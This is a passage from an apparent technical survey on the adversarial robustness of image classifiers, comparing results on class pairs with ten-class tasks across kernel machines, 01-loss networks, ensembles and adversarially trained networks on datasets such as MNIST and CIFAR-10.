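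Penka's algorithm considers groups of any size but keeps only a small selection at a time. It starts with single images, then builds new groups by adding, swapping or removing images in the groups that the current best attack uses. Keeping a small selection is practical because some optimal attack uses no more groups than there are images, however many classes there are. The search can end without finding the best attack, but every attack it finds still gives a lower bound on the floor.

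### Floors for cross-entropy with several classes

García Trillos and García Trillos showed that the hypergraph constraints stay the same when the loss is cross-entropy instead of the number of errors, as used so far, and that, as with two classes, one minimizes the average of $-\log q_v$. In the three-image example, the lowest cross-entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if the images share pictures only in pairs, and $\ln 3$, or 1.10, if all three share one. In both cases, the lowest cross-entropy on each pairwise task is again the same, $\ln 2$.

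They also study a family of losses between the two,

$$\ell_\alpha(q)=\frac{1-q^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0, this loss is the probability of error, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. The loss rises with α for any given $q$, so a lower bound for a smaller α also holds for a larger one, though it is weaker.

They tested α = 0, 0.75 and 1 on 50 images each of the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Allowing three-image conflicts raised the floors, but only slightly at small budgets. Under L∞, the floors rose in steps because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. The cross-entropy calculation failed to converge at large L∞ budgets, so the floor for α = 0.75 is a useful substitute there because it is closer to the cross-entropy floor than the error floor is.

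## Whether models trained on fewer classes are more robust

Studies of trained networks have produced conflicting results on whether fewer classes improve robustness. Qian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were more robust when they had fewer labels to learn. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that ordinarily trained networks were more robust when they had more labels. The most likely reason for the conflict is the difference in training, but the studies also used different tasks and scoring methods. Neither tested plain class pairs such as automobile versus truck.

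### Nine ways to lose an image

An attacker of a ten-class model succeeds on an automobile image if any of the nine wrong labels can overtake "automobile" under some allowed perturbation. Let $r_j$ be the share of automobile images on which wrong label $j$ can do so. The model's robust error $R$ on automobiles then satisfies

$$\max_j r_j\;\le\;R\;\le\;\sum_j r_j$$

If each of the nine other classes can be made to outscore "automobile" on 2% of the images, $R$ is between 2% and 18%. It is 2% if the images are the same for all nine classes and 18% if no two classes share an image.

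A ten-class model can therefore misclassify many more images under attack than a two-class model, even if it separates each pair of classes equally well. A fair test of whether training on fewer classes improves robustness has to control for the number of wrong classes available.

The bound holds only when all nine comparisons are made within one model. Suppose instead that nine separate networks, each trained on automobiles and one other class, each have a robust error of 2% on automobiles. A ten-class network has to draw all its boundaries with the same parameters, and its boundary between automobiles and trucks may be much closer to the images than the two-class network's. Its robust error on automobiles could be 40% or 1%.

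The upper limit does apply if all 45 pair networks vote. If the nine networks trained on automobiles all withstand the attack on an image, "automobile" gets nine votes. Every other class has lost to "automobile" once, so it has at most eight. The voting system therefore fails on at most 18% of automobiles, but we can't infer from this how often a network trained on ten classes at once would fail.

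### A single pair inside a ten-class model

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, studied pairs of classes within the ten-class task. They assume that some mistakes matter more than others. For example, mistaking malware for a harmless program is worse than the reverse. The user lists the label changes that matter, and training protects against those.

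Their method uses a certificate, a number $J_\varepsilon(x,t)$ that the true class's lead over label $t$ provably never falls below within the budget. If $J_\varepsilon(x,t)$ is positive, no allowed perturbation can turn the image into a $t$. To protect cats from becoming airplanes, the trainer minimizes the ordinary loss on all ten classes plus

$$\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\text{cat}}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{cats}}\log\!\big(1+e^{-J_\varepsilon(x,\,\text{airplane})}\big)$$

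where $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of cats and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. This is the loss for robust two-class logistic regression, with the certified lead in place of the worst-case margin.

The table gives the share of test images that the method could not certify. The baseline is a network trained to resist every change of label.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Change of label | Baseline | Cost-sensitive training |
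|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Cat to airplane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Frog to bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dog to anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Any vehicle to any animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0 to 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0 to anything else | 3.67% | 0.92% |

The baseline results for the digit 0 illustrate the nine-rivals bound. Of the 980 test images of 0, 36 lacked a certificate against at least one of the nine wrong labels and 9 of those lacked one against "2", so a study of 0 versus 2 alone would have missed the other 27.

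Protecting against fewer kinds of misclassification often brought a larger improvement. The uncertified share fell by 72% for cat to airplane and 94% for frog to bird, but by only a third for vehicles to animals. Zhang and Evans argue that general robust training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent misclassifications that don't matter. If so, a two-class model might be more robust because it has only one boundary to make robust.

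This evidence is indirect. The baseline trains only on the worst-case loss, while the cost-sensitive network also trains on unperturbed images, so they differ in more than which class changes they protect against. That may be why clean error also fell, from 31.8% to 28.6% in the cat-to-airplane network. A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, so some of the improvement could come from networks being easier to certify rather than harder to attack. The cat-to-airplane penalty also doesn't cover attacks that change the prediction from cat to another class, such as dog.

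### Adding classes one at a time

A simpler experiment is to train on two classes, then three, and so on up to ten. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, did this with ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked each network only on images it had classified correctly. On all three datasets, networks trained on more classes tended to resist fewer attacks.

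Adding classes also adds training images, which could affect robustness. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained nine MNIST networks, the first on the digits 0 and 1 and the last on all ten digits. They ran the experiment once with every available image, which kept the number of images per digit roughly constant, and once with a fixed total of 10,000. Robustness fell as they added digits in both versions, so neither the number of images per digit nor the total alone explains the decline. They used a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, because a strong attack might have obscured the differences between the networks.

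Neither experiment controls for the fact that each new class gives the attacker another wrong label to aim for. Both also added classes in numerical order. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore started with airplane and automobile, a fairly robust pair, and then added bird, cat and deer, the three least robust classes in the study by Sutton and colleagues. Some of the decline on CIFAR-10 may come from which classes were added rather than how many.

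### The same images with fewer labels

Qian and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They kept every CIFAR-10 image and changed only the labels. If the target class is dog, the first model learns two labels, "dog" and "other". The next learns "dog", "cat" and "other", and each later model takes one more class out of "other" until the last one learns all ten. They repeated this with 20 random orderings of the classes, varying the target and the order of the others.

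All the models are then tested on the same task, telling the target class from everything else. If the target class is dog, an attack counts only if it makes a model label a dog as something else or something else as a dog. An attack that makes the ten-label model label a cat as a deer does not count, because the two-label model could not make that mistake.

ResNet-18 networks trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 0.5 had nearly the same robust accuracy with six labels as with ten, but clearly higher robust accuracy with four, and higher still with two. The irrelevant boundaries can't explain this rise, because the control leaves them out.

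With ordinary training and no attacker, accuracy on the same test instead rose slightly with more labels. Other work on clean accuracy mostly agrees. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), training on all ten CIFAR-10 labels raised accuracy at separating animals from vehicles from 98.42% to 99.20%. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) found that finer labels helped only with small datasets and suited larger networks better than smaller ones. Dataset size and network size could also change how labels affect robustness.

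Two features of the design may favour the two-label model. One is the attack used in training. When the two-label model trains on a cat image, the attack pushes the image towards "dog", as in the test. When the ten-label model trains on the same image, the attack pushes it towards whichever wrong label raises the loss most, which may be "deer" or "frog". The ten-label model therefore trains less on the cat-to-dog attacks used in the test.

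The dog-versus-other task is also imbalanced, so a model can classify most of the test images correctly under attack by favouring "other", while misclassifying more of the dogs. Reporting robust accuracy separately for dogs and for everything else would show whether this happened.

### Ten two-class models in place of one

Qian and colleagues then tested whether simple models can solve the full ten-class task. Their system, ROBIN, consists of ten one-versus-rest networks, each adversarially trained separately, and predicts the class whose network gives the highest score. The imbalance is less of a concern here because the test is ordinary ten-class classification and the researchers balanced the CIFAR-10 training batches.

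| Network and budget | Clean, ten-class | Clean, ROBIN | PGD, ten-class | PGD, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 0.5 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-18, L∞ 8/255 | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50, L2 0.5 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Small convolutional network, L2 0.5 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.5% | 55.5% |

The gain is only one or two percentage points for the larger networks. The L2 budget is uncertain because an appendix lists the same ResNet-18 accuracies under a budget of 1.0. ROBIN's advantage was greatest against large perturbations. It led the ten-class ResNet-18 by 5.9 points when the perturbation budget was twice the one used in training, but trailed by 1.4 points when it was half the one used in training.

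A lead of two points could disappear under a better attack. To fool ROBIN, PGD must find a direction that lowers the correct network's score while raising a wrong one's. Qian and colleagues compared the gradient of the correct class's network with those of the other nine. The best-aligned of the nine had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They conclude that a perturbation that fools one network has little effect on the others, which would make ROBIN truly harder to fool. But conflicting gradients can also slow an attack, so that it misses perturbations that would fool the model.

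Some of their results suggest that this is a real concern. On the small convolutional network, they also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification. Against the ten-class model it was about as strong as PGD, leaving 47.9% accuracy compared with PGD's 47.5%. Against ROBIN it left 65.6% compared with PGD's 55.5%, so it was evidently less effective against ten networks than against one.

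Other results are more reassuring. Doubling the number of PGD steps lowered ROBIN's accuracy on ResNet-18 by only 0.1 points. The two strongest attacks on that model broke 3,641 and 3,263 test images, with 3,259 broken by both. Counting an image as lost if either attack broke it gives an accuracy of 63.55%, close to the reported 63.6%. Both attacks use the same gradients, though, so they may miss the same adversarial examples. A better check would be to attack each image nine times, each time raising the logit of a different wrong class relative to that of the correct class, and then to run an attack that uses no gradients.

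Such a measurement can greatly overstate robustness. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, describe an earlier defence by Verma and Swami, which combined networks that each learned a different grouping of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, but accuracy fell below 5% when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks' raw outputs, bypassing the functions that had masked the gradients.

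Philippon and Gagné rebuilt the defence with 16 fully separate networks and attacked it with similar methods. Without adversarial training, it kept 26.4% accuracy, compared with 1.4% when groups of four networks shared most of their layers. Another objection to ROBIN is that its advantage comes from using ten networks instead of one. When Philippon and Gagné combined 16 ordinary ten-class networks, accuracy under attack fell to about zero. At least with ordinary training, giving the networks different two-class tasks therefore seems to help more than just using many networks. Nobody has compared ROBIN with ten adversarially trained ten-class networks.

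Splitting a task into simpler classifications doesn't always make a system more robust. Qian and colleagues also built a two-stage classifier that first separated animals from objects and then chose among the six animals or the four objects. An attacker can cause an error at either stage, and the system was less robust than a single ten-class network.

### When more labels helped

Li, Pan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, starting from a theory about what networks learn. In their model, the examples form $k$ clusters, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an example. Each value has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A two-class task sorts the clusters into two groups, $J_+$ and $J_-$.

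They proved that ordinary gradient descent on the two labels leads a small two-layer network to merge the clusters in each group. Instead of learning to recognize each centre, every neuron learns the average of its group's centres. The network's decision then depends roughly on

$$f(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\;-\;\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x$$

This is accurate on unperturbed examples. An example near a centre in $J_+$ gets a score of about $d$, because it matches its own centre and is perpendicular to the rest. But the weights are a sum of $k$ perpendicular vectors, so their combined length is $\sqrt{kd}$. The distance from the example to the decision boundary is the score divided by that length:

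$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

The attacker does this by subtracting a small multiple of each centre in $J_+$ and adding a small multiple of each centre in $J_-$. The network sums the effects of these small changes.

If the network trains on $k$ labels instead, gradient descent gives each centre its own neurons. Adding up the probabilities within each group then gives a two-class classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that this classifier withstands perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, so its advantage over the averaging network grows with the square root of the number of clusters. With $k=10$ and $d=3{,}072$, the averaging network fails at a distance of about 17.5. No classifier can be robust around every centre beyond a distance of about 39, which is half the distance of $\sqrt{2d}$ between centres.

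Training on finer labels doesn't guarantee a more robust network. The researchers also constructed a network that fits all $k$ labels almost perfectly but is about as fragile as the averaging network. The advantage of finer labels therefore depends on which solution gradient descent finds.

The proof also assumes conditions that no image dataset meets. It requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constant factors. The theorem's requirements are probably stricter than necessary, since simulations with ten clusters and 3,072 values showed the same averaging. But photographs of a class don't form one round cluster.

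For the image experiments, Li, Pan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, without adversarial training, on either two labels or ten. The two-label MNIST task was to distinguish odd digits from even ones. The two-label CIFAR-10 task was to distinguish the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) from the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). On both datasets, the networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD as the perturbation budget grew, for both L2 and L∞. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

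The CIFAR-10 grouping is unusually hard because it separates automobile from truck and cat from dog. Qian and colleagues used the same split as the first stage of their two-stage classifier and found it much easier to attack than a split between animals and objects. Training with separate cat and dog labels might help more on this task than on one that groups the two together.

The scoring may also favour the ten-label networks. To get a two-class answer, the researchers added the five logits for one group and subtracted the five for the other. This difference combines ten logits and can be large, so if their PGD attack used cross-entropy on it, rounding could have stalled the attack more often on the ten-label networks. An attack that used the difference as its loss would show whether this happened.

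### What could explain the conflict

| | Qian and colleagues | Li, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial, L2 budget of 0.5 | Ordinary |
| Two-class task | One class v. the other nine | Odd v. even digits; five CIFAR-10 classes v. five |
| Choice of classes | 20 random orderings | One fixed grouping per dataset |
| Two-class answer from ten labels | Whether the target class is the top label | Difference between two sums of logits |
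| Test perturbations | L2 | L2 and L∞ |
| More robust model | Fewer labels | Ten labels |

Adversarial training is the most plausible explanation because it counteracts averaging. In Li, Pan and colleagues' simulations, a network trained adversarially on two labels partly separated the clusters and became almost as robust as one trained on ten labels. Qian and colleagues trained all the networks in their experiment adversarially, so finer labels could add less robustness.

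That would explain equal robustness, but Qian and colleagues found that extra labels reduced it. The mismatch between the training attack and the test could explain this. Philippon and Gagné saw a similar effect when they trained their 16 networks adversarially. Perturbations aimed at each network separately gave 41.6% robust accuracy, while perturbations aimed at the whole system gave 34.2%. Limited capacity could also be the reason, since a ten-label network has to learn robust boundaries that the two-class test doesn't cover.

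The type of task could also matter, because the averaging theorem assumes two groups of similar size, and a one-versus-rest task doesn't have them. Averaging could still happen within the "other" group, since it merges nine classes.

To separate these explanations, an experiment could train the same network on the same images with two labels and with ten, with and without adversarial training, on both one-versus-rest and grouped tasks. Each of the eight combinations would need several class splits and training runs. The same attack on the same two-class score would test every network. If adversarial training is the cause, ten-label networks should be more robust than two-label networks on both tasks without it and less robust on both with it. If the task is the cause, ten-label networks should be more robust on the grouped tasks and less robust on the one-versus-rest tasks, with or without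 adversarial training.

A ninth set of networks would be trained on ten labels, with attacks aimed only at the boundary between the two classes. If these networks were as robust as the two-label networks, the loss of robustness seen with extra labels would be due to the training attack rather than the labels themselves.

### Where plain class pairs fit in

The work above concerns models trained on images from all ten classes. A network for automobile versus truck is trained on only a fifth of the images, so it differs from a ten-class network in both its labels and its data. The averaging that Li, Pan and colleagues describe also cannot occur in it unless each class contains several clusters, such as sedans and SUVs among automobiles.

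Gupta and Amin (2020) come closest to testing plain pairs in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*. They trained a network on each of the 45 pairs of classes without adversarial training, combined the networks into a ten-class system and attacked it with PGD. They did the same with ten one-versus-rest networks.

| System | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
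|---|---|---|
| 45 pair networks | 59.17% | 4.65% |
| Ten one-versus-rest networks | 70.74% | 2.83% |
| One ten-class network | 70.29% | 15.46% |

The pair networks did worst on MNIST and much worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. The single network's final layer may have used one of Gupta and Amin's codes, so it may not be a standard ten-class model. Qian and colleagues also tried combining pairs, with adversarial training, but gave up because clean accuracy dropped too much.

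These failures may come more from how the networks' scores are combined than from the two-class networks themselves. When the system classifies an automobile, 36 of its 45 networks were not trained on automobiles. The cat-versus-dog network, for example, still outputs a score, which Gupta and Amin add to the total for cat or dog. An attacker can exploit those 36 arbitrary outputs. Under voting, a class that wins all nine of its pairs is guaranteed to win overall, because any other class can win at most eight. Adding scores loses this guarantee, because eight confident scores for a wrong class can total more than nine narrow wins for the right one.

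A direct comparison would train an automobile-versus-truck network and a ten-class network in the same way, then test both on the 2,000 automobile and truck test images. Only the automobile and truck logits of the ten-class network would count, so the other eight classes could not be wrong answers. The attack on each network would target the gap between the two logits. A second ten-class network, trained on only 1,000 images per class, would match the pair network's total of 10,000 training images and help separate the effect of extra classes from that of extra data.

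## Whether methods that win on pairs also win on ten classes

Researchers often use class pairs to show that one kind of model is more robust than another, but few test whether the same model also wins on ten classes. Yadav and colleagues tested both. Their kernel machines beat ordinarily trained neural networks on most pairs and, at large budgets, on ten classes too. Moving from grey images to colour photographs shrank this lead much more than adding classes did.

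### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose an attacker can make each of the nine wrong classes outscore "automobile" on 3% of automobile images under method A and on 5% under method B. Method A then does better on automobiles in all nine pairs. But with all ten classes, method A fails on 27% of automobiles if its nine groups of vulnerable images don't overlap, while method B fails on 5% if its nine groups all contain the same images.

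The ranking can therefore reverse even if training on ten classes leaves every boundary between two classes as robust as before. Such training usually also moves the boundaries and may weaken them more for one method than for another. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Kernel machines against networks

The kernel in a kernel machine is the formula for the similarity between a new image and a training image. The two kernels that matter most here, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, give lower values for images that are farther apart.

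Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with squared, hinge and logistic losses on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, using all 45 class pairs and the ten-class task in each dataset. They compared the kernel machines with fully connected networks and LeNet, a small convolutional network. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the highest clean accuracy rather than the highest robustness.

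As the perturbation budget grew, the kernel machines became more robust than the networks on most pairs. On T-shirt versus bag (classes 0 and 8 of Fashion-MNIST), a Gaussian kernel machine with logistic loss beat the fully connected network by 70.3 percentage points at an L∞ budget of 20/255. The network was therefore right on at most 29.7% of the images, far below the 50% it would get by always choosing the same class.

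The kernel machines also do better at large perturbation budgets on ten classes. The table gives accuracy under PGD for models without adversarial training. Both kernel machines use the Laplacian kernel. WideResNet is a much larger convolutional network than LeNet.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | LeNet | WideResNet | Kernel machine, squared loss | Kernel machine, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
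| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| KMNIST, 0 | 95.5% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| KMNIST, 8/255 | 87.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| KMNIST, 20/255 | 57.6% | 30.7% | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| KMNIST, 40/255 | 4.1% | 0.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% |

On KMNIST, both networks beat both kernel machines at 8/255 and lose to them at 20/255. On QMNIST, WideResNet beats the squared-loss machine at 12/255 and loses to it at 20/255. Which of these models is more robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget, and a ranking on pairs at one budget can't predict a ten-class ranking at another.

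Yadav and colleagues report that kernel machines lead networks by up to 70 points on pairs and 40 on ten classes. The drop is a poor measure of the effect of adding classes, because the 70 points come from a single favourable pair and the ten-class tables include a lead of 55 points. That lead is on Fashion-MNIST at 12/255, where the Laplacian machine with logistic loss scored 63.7% and LeNet scored 9.0%. They may have counted only kernel machines with nearly the same clean accuracy as the networks, which would exclude this result.

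In the most striking ten-class result, on KMNIST with perturbations of up to 40/255, a Gaussian kernel machine with logistic loss and no adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. But the networks were trained at 16/255, so the test allowed changes two and a half times as large as those used in training.

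The result also belongs to one kernel machine rather than to kernel machines in general. The other five combinations of kernel and loss scored between about 4% and 16% at the same budget, below both adversarially trained networks. (For one of the five, the Gaussian machine with hinge loss, the paper gives 16.2% in its text and 3.89% in a table.)

The logistic-loss machine did better in a comparison that doesn't depend on a single perturbation budget. Yadav and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 423 KMNIST test images. For the median image, the perturbation needed to fool the kernel machine was nearly twice as large as the one needed to fool either adversarially trained network. On pairs, they compared adversarially trained networks with a Laplacian machine that used squared loss. That machine won or lost depending on the pair and the norm, so the pair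 results don't describe the model that won on ten classes.

### From grey images to photographs

On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs: airplane versus frog, airplane versus horse, automobile versus cat, deer versus truck, and dog versus ship. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five, by at most 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and more robust under L∞ attacks. These LeNet results contradict the researchers' claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

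All five pairs happen to match a vehicle with an animal. A random draw of five from the 45 possible pairs would do this only about 3% of the time. Pairs like these were the hardest to attack on average in the networks that Sutton and colleagues trained. The kernel results leave out pairs of similar classes, such as cat versus dog and automobile versus truck, where the methods could rank differently.

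Yadav and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, for their ten-class test on photographs, and did not test kernel machines on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. On SVHN, a Laplacian kernel machine with squared loss was only about as robust as a fully connected network. The best model was a *recursive feature machine*, a kernel machine that repeatedly adjusts how much each direction in pixel space counts towards similarity.

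| Images | Class pairs | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, 28 by 28 | Kernel machines ahead on most pairs at large budgets | Kernel machines ahead at large budgets |
| Colour photographs | CIFAR-10: small lead over fully connected networks on four of five pairs, none over LeNet | SVHN: Laplacian machine level with the fully connected network; recursive feature machine ahead |

The kernel machines kept most of their advantage on ten classes, at least on grey images, but lost most of it on photographs even with two classes. One likely reason is that these kernels compare images by pixel distance, which predicts the class of a centred digit fairly well but the subject of a photograph poorly.

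A result on MNIST 0 versus 4 applies to ten-class CIFAR-10 only if it still holds when both the images and the number of classes change. For a result on CIFAR-10 automobile versus truck, only the number of classes changes. Testing all 45 MNIST pairs helps address the number of classes but not the change of images, which is the harder problem.

On SVHN, the ranking can also depend on how researchers select their models. The Gaussian recursive feature machine had 82.5% clean accuracy and 21.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while the same kernel before feature learning had 62.6% and 34.4%. Feature learning made the kernel more accurate at 2/255 but less accurate from 4/255 upwards, so choosing models by clean accuracy favours the one that is weaker against larger perturbations.

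### A high score that came from a weak attack

A *random-feature classifier* approximates a kernel machine at lower cost. It multiplies the image by a large random matrix, passes the results through a fixed function, and trains a linear classifier on the output. Yadav and colleagues found that classifiers of this type based on the Laplacian kernel mask their gradients. These are the results for one of them on ten-class KMNIST:

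| L∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

This classifier would rank far above the adversarially trained LeNet at 40/255 and almost level with the best kernel machine if PGD were the only attack used. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, lowers its accuracy to below the 10% that always predicting the same class would get.

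Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the random matrix. For the Laplacian kernel, the matrix's entries come from a distribution with many extreme values, which make the score rise and fall over tiny distances. The exact gradient at one point is then a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. SPSA compares the outputs at two separate points, which smooths out some of these fluctuations.

The same type of classifier also looked competitive with networks on Fashion-MNIST pairs when the researchers attacked it with PGD, but they warn against taking those results at face value. So rankings on pairs and on ten classes can agree and both be wrong, if the same attack fails in the same way on both.

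For the other kernel machines, SPSA found fewer adversarial examples than PGD. This is mildly reassuring, but SPSA was a fairly weak check because it used only 16 random draws per gradient estimate, or 32 for the logistic-loss machines. The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks could make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they think this is unlikely because the machines' scores should vary smoothly.

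### Why an earlier thesis found kernel machines fragile

Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, a master's thesis at MIT, concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. This seems to contradict the later results, but much of the difference comes from the choice of kernel. According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang tested hinge-loss machines with linear and Gaussian kernels. They found robustness with the Laplacian kernel and with properly tuned Gaussian ones. For images $x$ and $z$, the three kernels are

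$$x\cdot z,\qquad \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-z\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

for the linear, Gaussian and Laplacian respectively. A machine with the linear kernel is just a linear classifier, which fails when many small pixel changes add up. The length scale σ sets how close a training image must be to have much influence. When σ is very large, a Gaussian machine's score changes slowly and almost evenly across the images, so it can fail in much the same way. When σ is small, the nearest training images dominate.

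The experiments by Yadav and colleagues mostly agree with this. Shorter length scales generally made Laplacian machines more robust to large changes, but sometimes lowered clean accuracy. For Gaussian machines, the effect was less consistent across datasets. Smoother kernels were less robust on three of the four datasets.

The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On ten-class Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian machine with hinge loss scored 50.7% at 8/255, nearly twice LeNet's score, but it fell to 8.3% at 20/255 and almost zero at 40/255. Yadav and colleagues can therefore fairly call such a model more robust than a network, although Wang could also fairly call it non-robust.

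Wang concluded from theoretical work that high clean accuracy is more likely than not to conflict with high robust accuracy, so anyone who wants a robust model should choose a suitable type of model or train for robustness directly. The kernel results fit that advice, since the choice of kernel made a large difference without adversarial training.

### The 01-loss classifiers

The evidence for 01-loss classifiers comes almost entirely from pairs of classes. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, they were much more robust than a conventional network on airplane versus automobile when attacked with images designed to fool a substitute model. This attack depends on *transfer*, which means that images that fool the substitute also fool the target.

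Transfer attacks from conventional models are a weak test of 01-loss models. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, from the same research group, reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between the two kinds of model. An attack that uses a conventional substitute can therefore fail to find the images that would fool a 01-loss network, even if there are many of them.

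Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, tried two attacks that need no substitute model. Both start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, using only the predicted labels. The attacks were so slow that the researchers tested only five images, all from airplane versus automobile. Fooling the 01-loss network took a larger L2 change than fooling the conventional network on four images, and a smaller one on the fifth (0.52 against 0.64). Five images are too few to rank the two methods.

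The larger test again used a substitute model. At a perturbation of 0.125 (about 32/255), the 01-loss network had 40% accuracy and the conventional network had almost none, but always guessing the same class would have scored 50%. A bigger 01-loss network beat LeNet by about 11 points at that perturbation. The two were about equal at perturbations up to 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

*Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* (2023) later reported a stronger test, covering all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs. Xue and Roshan attacked four kinds of small network with PGD, using a group of networks for each kind. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for three kinds and to 31% for the 01-loss networks. This supports the earlier ranking across many pairs, but 31% is still well below the 50% that a constant answer would score.

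Even the 31% may be too high. These networks use sign units, which output only +1 or −1. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD needs a smooth approximation to make progress. One of the three other kinds of network also had sign units, but its training used such an approximation, so a similar one is likely to work well for the attacker. Nothing in the training of the 01-loss networks encourages an approximation to work well on them. The study did not include a network with sign units trained without gradients on the usual cross-entropy loss, which would have been a useful control.

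Roshan has publicly invited others to attack the 01-loss networks on CIFAR-10 pairs, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. To win, an attacker must reduce accuracy to almost 0%. An attack that cut it from 31% to 10% would not count, although it would greatly weaken the claim of robustness. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (Xue and Roshan, 2024) describes the challenge as undefeated, but that is weak evidence unless we know how many people tried.

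They also tested the method on two-class text tasks, with an attack that replaces words with similar ones. On film reviews, a group of 01-loss networks kept 51% accuracy, while conventional networks of the same design fell to 0%. When both kinds used convolutional layers, the 01-loss version kept 0.2% and the conventional one 0.3%. Changing how the 01-loss version combined information across the review raised its accuracy to 67.9%. The ranking thus depended on the network's design even when there were always two classes.

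No one seems to have published an attack on 01-loss networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Xue (2021), in *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, includes a method for handling several classes, and the 2023 paper describes its own results as far from those of multi-class and convolutional networks. The closest ten-class evidence, from *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), is discouraging. A network with sign units scored 51% on adversarial images from STL-10, within the 46% to 58% range of three conventional networks. That network used random filters rather than training on the 01 loss, so this is not a direct test, but it shows that having no usable gradient isn't enough to make a model robust.

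### When a ranking on pairs is informative

A ranking of methods on pairs is most likely to hold on ten classes if it holds on most of the 45 pairs, including the hard ones, and across a range of perturbation budgets. A lead of 5 points on 40 pairs is better evidence than a lead of 70 points on one. The winning method's accuracy under attack should also stay above 50%, the level expected from random guessing between two classes.

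The attack has to suit every model in the comparison. If a new attack changes the ranking on even a few pairs, the ten-class ranking needs to be checked with that attack too.

The method should also be essentially the same on pairs and on ten classes. This is a problem for adversarially trained kernel machines, whose training problem is convex only with two classes. A win on pairs could come from the easier optimization, which is lost with ten classes.

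Results on pairs can sometimes show that a system that combines pair classifiers by voting is more robust than a ten-class model. The voting system's error rate on automobiles, for example, is at most the sum of the nine pair classifiers' error rates on automobiles. If that sum is 9% and an attack with the same perturbation budget makes the ten-class model misclassify 20% of automobiles, the voting system is certainly more robust on that class. The pair error rates must be proven upper bounds, because error rates measured with an attack can be too low if the attack misses some adversarial examples.

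Most methods have no such link between the two settings, so researchers have to run the ten-class test. They can use pairs to narrow a long list of methods and then train the best few on all ten classes. Including one or two methods that did badly on pairs would also show whether screening on pairs had ruled out a method that works well on ten classes.
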